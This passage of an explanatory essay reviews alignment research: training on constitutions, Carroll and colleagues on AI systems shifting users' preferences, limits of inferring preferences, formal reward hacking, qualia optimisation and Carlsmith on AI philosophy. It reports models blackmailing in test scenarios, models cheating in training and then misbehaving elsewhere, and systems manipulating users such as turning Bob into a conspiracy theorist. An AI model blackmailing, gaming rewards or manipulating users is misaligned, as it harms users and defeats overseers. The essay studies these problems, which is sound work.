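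Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved more when it had another name in the scenario. To change what a model falls back on, they trained one on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

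These are good results for explained principles, but most of the experiments trained the model to imitate text, without a reward. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same situations in reinforcement learning. But their main comparison is between examples of good conduct with and without reasons, so it is only indirect evidence against rewards. The reasons are those the model writes for the user, and the experiments don't establish that they produce its behaviour. After training on the documents, a model answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself.

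Lindsey was less optimistic seven months later, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's view is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over much better than others. But it is a reason not to infer that a model has acquired the values in its constitution from a 1% failure rate on three kinds of temptation.

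### From a constitution to a training signal

A constitution can express values without numbers, but training on it still relies on a number. Anthropic's researchers broke the constitution into sections, and Claude wrote dilemmas based on them, then drafted and revised the advice. Training adjusted the network's weights so that it predicted the resulting text with a lower loss, a number that is higher when the predictions are worse. Turner had pointed out that a loss reshapes a network in much the same way as a reward. A network can learn to produce sentences about honesty without becoming honest, just as the nursery robot could bin litter without responding to litter. And because Claude judged which advice fitted the constitution, the result also depended on its own understanding of words like "honest", which had not been fixed in advance.

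This objection is correct, but a text can convey much more than a score. The hospital robot that lost a point for opening a patient's letters could learn only that opening them was bad. A page explaining whom the rule protects, and when that person might want an exception, gives the network something to learn from at every word. It also gives people reasons they can read and dispute before training starts.

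A more serious difficulty is that the same model is also rewarded for other things, such as writing programs that pass tests, and these rewards may conflict with the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Developers would still have to find a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

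Learning to cheat in training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes openly available models that learned to cheat in training and then behaved very badly on some unrelated tests, though not consistently. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use such measurements to look for rewards that undo what the constitution was meant to teach.

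## Where has a formal model clarified the original question?

Training can change what an agent values, and the agent can then change what its users value. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that most alignment methods assume users' values never change in this way. They imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she then tells it to forget that and order fast food, it has to disobey one of the two requests. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction may instead soothe her worries about her health, because that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She would end up content, but her earlier self might be horrified.

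### Whose preferences count?

Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP by giving a person a separate reward function for each state of mind, and by letting the AI's actions move the person between states of mind. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he reverts as soon as the system stops. Each version of Bob has a view about what the system should do, whichever version he happens to be at the time:

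| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts once a day for ten days, and each day's reward is how Bob rates that day at the time. Doing nothing earns a total of 100. Showing him conspiracies every day earns −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other nine, a total of 800, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Over two days, doing nothing would earn 20 and showing him conspiracies would earn 0, so the system would leave him alone.

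No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, so somebody has to choose which one counts, and when. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. If Bob starts out as he is now, they have these results over ten days:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's on each day | Shows conspiracies |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to every day | Shows conspiracies |
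| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, applied to every day | Nothing |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the system | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's on each day, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Nothing |
| Myopic | Bob's today, ignoring the future | Nothing |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Bob the designer picks | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Nothing |

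Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone but go wrong in other cases. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward objective keeps him one, and pushes him back if he ever changes his mind. It can also push people away from their starting preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that maximizes his initial reward makes him a poet and leaves him miserable, and the natural-shifts objective has the same fault. The myopic objective favours clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust.

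Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows influence only if every version of the person rates the result at least as highly as the result of inaction. It could permit lessons that a student values both before and after learning the subject. But it often permits only inaction, and it works only if inaction is an acceptable baseline, which it isn't for a car on a motorway.

In the most instructive case, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. When she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but an objective defined only on these numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Whether a change of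 mind is legitimate therefore can't depend only on how strongly the earlier and later selves feel about it.

One could reply that the description of the two cases is incomplete. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on this, and that their reward functions rate what the system does but don't directly rate a change from one state of mind to another. Someone may welcome being persuaded by evidence and resent being frightened into the same opinion. A designer could add that distinction to the model, just as she could add Ann's promise to the state. But she would have to know that the distinction matters, and she couldn't learn that from the numbers for Bob and Diana.

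The comparison also shows that developers have been unintentionally choosing between Alice's earlier and later selves. A recommender system rewarded for each click roughly maximizes real-time reward. Human-feedback training is closer to maximizing final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. These matches are approximate, as Carroll and colleagues say, but they give developers a reason to look for unintended influence.

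### Wanting something or planning badly

A machine that watches people instead of relying on anyone's ratings can't work out what they want from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and weakness of will. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

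Suppose Sam smokes every evening. All of these explanations fit:

| Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | Sam's planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Always picks the best option |
| −1 | 1 | Always picks the worst option |
| 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |

The proof is just as short for more complicated behaviour. Any reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. Watching Sam for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answers are also behaviour, and somebody has to decide whether he is being honest with himself.

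Suppose a robot meant to help Sam can either bring him his cigarettes or hide them. It earns 1 if it does what he wants and −1 if it doesn't, so a wrong guess means a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, whatever he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, as long as every reward function remains possible, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one.

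When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference doesn't rule out the second explanation of Sam, in which he always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other. The third needs little more than a description of what Sam does.

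Most of his friends would say that he wants to quit but weakens when he is stressed. That explanation is probably longer than any of these, because it has to include how much stress weakens him, and when. Real biases have many such details. In one experiment, what people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally for this claim about length and call it a conjecture. Their result about the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it assumes a reasonable programming language.

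An observer therefore needs what they call a normative assumption, one about what people want or how rational people are that can't be learned from the observations. Many methods for learning rewards assume that people mostly choose what they want and make random mistakes. On that assumption, Sam wants to smoke. A doctor might assume instead that what he says in the morning counts for more than what he does at night. Both assumptions are compatible with everything he does.

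Hardly anybody would object to ruling out a planner that always picks the worst option, but people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Evidence from inside a person's head might help identify what they want. Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, either to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. She wants the money if she calls because her cards give her a better than even chance of winning, and she wants to flatter him if she calls because his confident manner convinces her that she will lose. Her reasoning distinguishes the two goals even though the action is the same. But reading her reasoning off her brain would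 require knowing what its signals mean, which is another problem of interpretation.

The same difficulty affects the other Bob, who saw the conspiracy theories. His preferences may have changed, or somebody may have tampered with his planner while his preferences stayed the same, and his later behaviour fits both explanations equally well.

### When can a proxy never mislead?

If designers can't find the true reward function, they have to train on a substitute, or proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking by comparing how the two functions rank policies. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, improving an agent's proxy score never lowers its true score.

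"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. It is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the two clean rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as chance plays no part in which rooms the robot cleans. It sometimes scores two policies equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference.

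Forgetting the kitchen looks safe, then, until the robot can leave things to chance. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

If a proxy reward never ranks a worse policy above a better one, it can't tie two policies that the true reward ranks differently. Suppose it did tie them. Giving the worse policy a small chance of doing something that scores higher by the proxy would make the proxy rank it first, and if the chance were small enough, the true reward would still rank it second. If both policies already had the highest possible proxy score, giving the better one a small chance of doing something that scores lower would have the same effect.

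Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rates all policies equally. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, some imperfect proxies are safe, but it is easy to end up with an unsafe one. For example, if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

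If human values are the true reward, a reward for a narrow task is a hackable proxy for them. This counts against the common hope that a designer can reward the task and leave the rest of those values out. Skalse and colleagues suggest using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

Skalse and colleagues also say that their definition is arguably too strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover that policy. Hackable proxies also don't always lead to bad behaviour. In experiments they cite by Pan and colleagues, bad behaviour occurred in five of nine settings.

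*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition. It starts with a proxy that tracks the true reward reasonably well under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts an agent as hacking the proxy only if it does worse than that policy by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee against hacking in this sense. The definition is closer to what worries people, but it depends on the choice of base policy. The same driving might count as hacking when compared with a careful driver's policy but not when compared with a reckless driver's.

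### Assuming that an AI can feel

A formal model can also be useful when it assumes an answer to the hardest question, provided its author says so. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) asks how designers should take account of an AI system's experiences, if it has any. (Qualia are what experiences feel like, such as the painfulness of pain.) In slides for a talk on the subject, Thomas's first listed assumption is that AI agents are conscious.

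To put this in mathematical terms, Thomas draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Reinforcement-learning agents often compute a temporal-difference error, the gap between how well things are going and how well the agent expected them to go. Dopamine seems to play a similar role in parts of the brain. If similar roles bring similar feelings, a positive error might feel good to the agent. Thomas notes that this needs a further assumption, because functionalism alone doesn't imply that such states feel like anything.

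Suppose a designer scores an agent's experience by adding up its prediction errors, meaning the reward it gets minus the reward it expected. An agent that expects 10 and gets 10 has an error of 0, while one that expects 4 and gets 10 has an error of 6. The designer could therefore improve the score by making the agent pessimistic. Anyone who thinks this wouldn't make the agent's life better has a reason to change the measure before somebody optimizes it. But the calculation is no evidence that either agent feels anything. Thomas presents the methods as preliminary explorations, and a company that cited them to show that its agents were happy would be relying on its own assumption that the score measures happiness.

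### What made these results informative

A sceptic could say that philosophers and economists knew most of this already. Parfit described the reluctant poet in 1984. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no description of what is implies what ought to be. Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize it, dates from 1975.

The formal versions add to the older ideas. Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to abandon a hope that Hume's argument leaves open, that a preference for simple explanations would reveal what people want. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly how closely a proxy must match the real goal to be safe, which Goodhart's law doesn't specify. A developer who knows about Parfit's poet still has to find out which of the poet's selves a given training method favours, and Carroll and colleagues make that much easier.

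These results didn't require knowing the right reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it change, Armstrong and Mindermann let it be anything, and Skalse and colleagues compared arbitrary pairs of reward functions. A theorist can ask what holds for all reward functions, while a designer has to pick one to train an agent. The proof about fair risk scores also covered every program and didn't require choosing a definition of fairness first.

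The conclusions also pass the second of the four tests, because they make sense in ordinary language. For example, you can't tell from Sam's smoking alone whether he wants to smoke. People can check that claim against their own experience, and dispute it, without using the formulas.

### From philosophy to engineering

In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, used causation to illustrate the route he hoped such questions would take. Philosophers wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. For example, if two things are unrelated in general but become related among cases where a third thing happens, the third may be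 their common effect. Engineers then wrote software that makes such inferences in seconds.

In the same essay, Muehlhauser warns that people are good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at "turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything out". His example is Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some sophisticated thinkers announced that it solved the problem of how to learn from experience, but it did not fully solve it.

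Causation may be an unusually favourable case for formal modelling, because causal claims can often be tested. If software infers that a drug prevents headaches, doctors can give the drug to half of a group of patients and compare the two halves. No similar trial would show whether Diana's trainer was right to nudge her. A trial could show that she was glad afterwards, but Bob was glad afterwards too, so her gladness wouldn't settle the question.

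### Which questions can wait?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks people don't need to finish the philosophy before they build capable AI. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he describes philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. AI systems will meet many such cases, so they need to be both able and disposed to extend concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith expects the ability to come with general progress and considers the disposition the harder part.

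On this view, questions about consciousness, the foundations of ethics and the theory of rational choice matter a great deal for the long run, but nobody has to settle them now. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Developers can first build systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use those systems to help with the subtler questions. Carlsmith adds that a concept such as honesty has to withstand only as much pressure as an AI puts on it, and that an AI that is honest without trying to maximize honesty puts less pressure on it. Skalse and colleagues' result supports this last point, since it concerns what can go wrong when an agent keeps pushing a score higher.

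Manipulation is the main exception. An AI that helps with philosophy will talk to people from the start, and may predict their responses far better than they can. It can't always ask them what counts as manipulation, because its wording may determine their answer. Carroll and colleagues' numbers did not settle this question for Bob and Diana, and Carlsmith thinks that getting it wrong on a large scale could be an existential catastrophe.

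Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, and suggests that upgraded versions of current models could make competent philosophical decisions. This is partly because philosophy requires no contact with the physical world, so AI could do it quickly. But the lack of contact would also make mistakes hard to catch. Carlsmith points out that ethics, unlike forecasting, never gets feedback from later events. He recommends training on good examples of philosophical reasoning and studying how models extend concepts to new cases.

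A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay objects that human judgments of philosophy may not be safe targets for a system much better at persuasion than its judges. The reader adds that philosophical traditions disagree, so developers would have to impose their own on everyone else or find a way to combine them all. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the question of whose values it should have, and takes no strong position on either.
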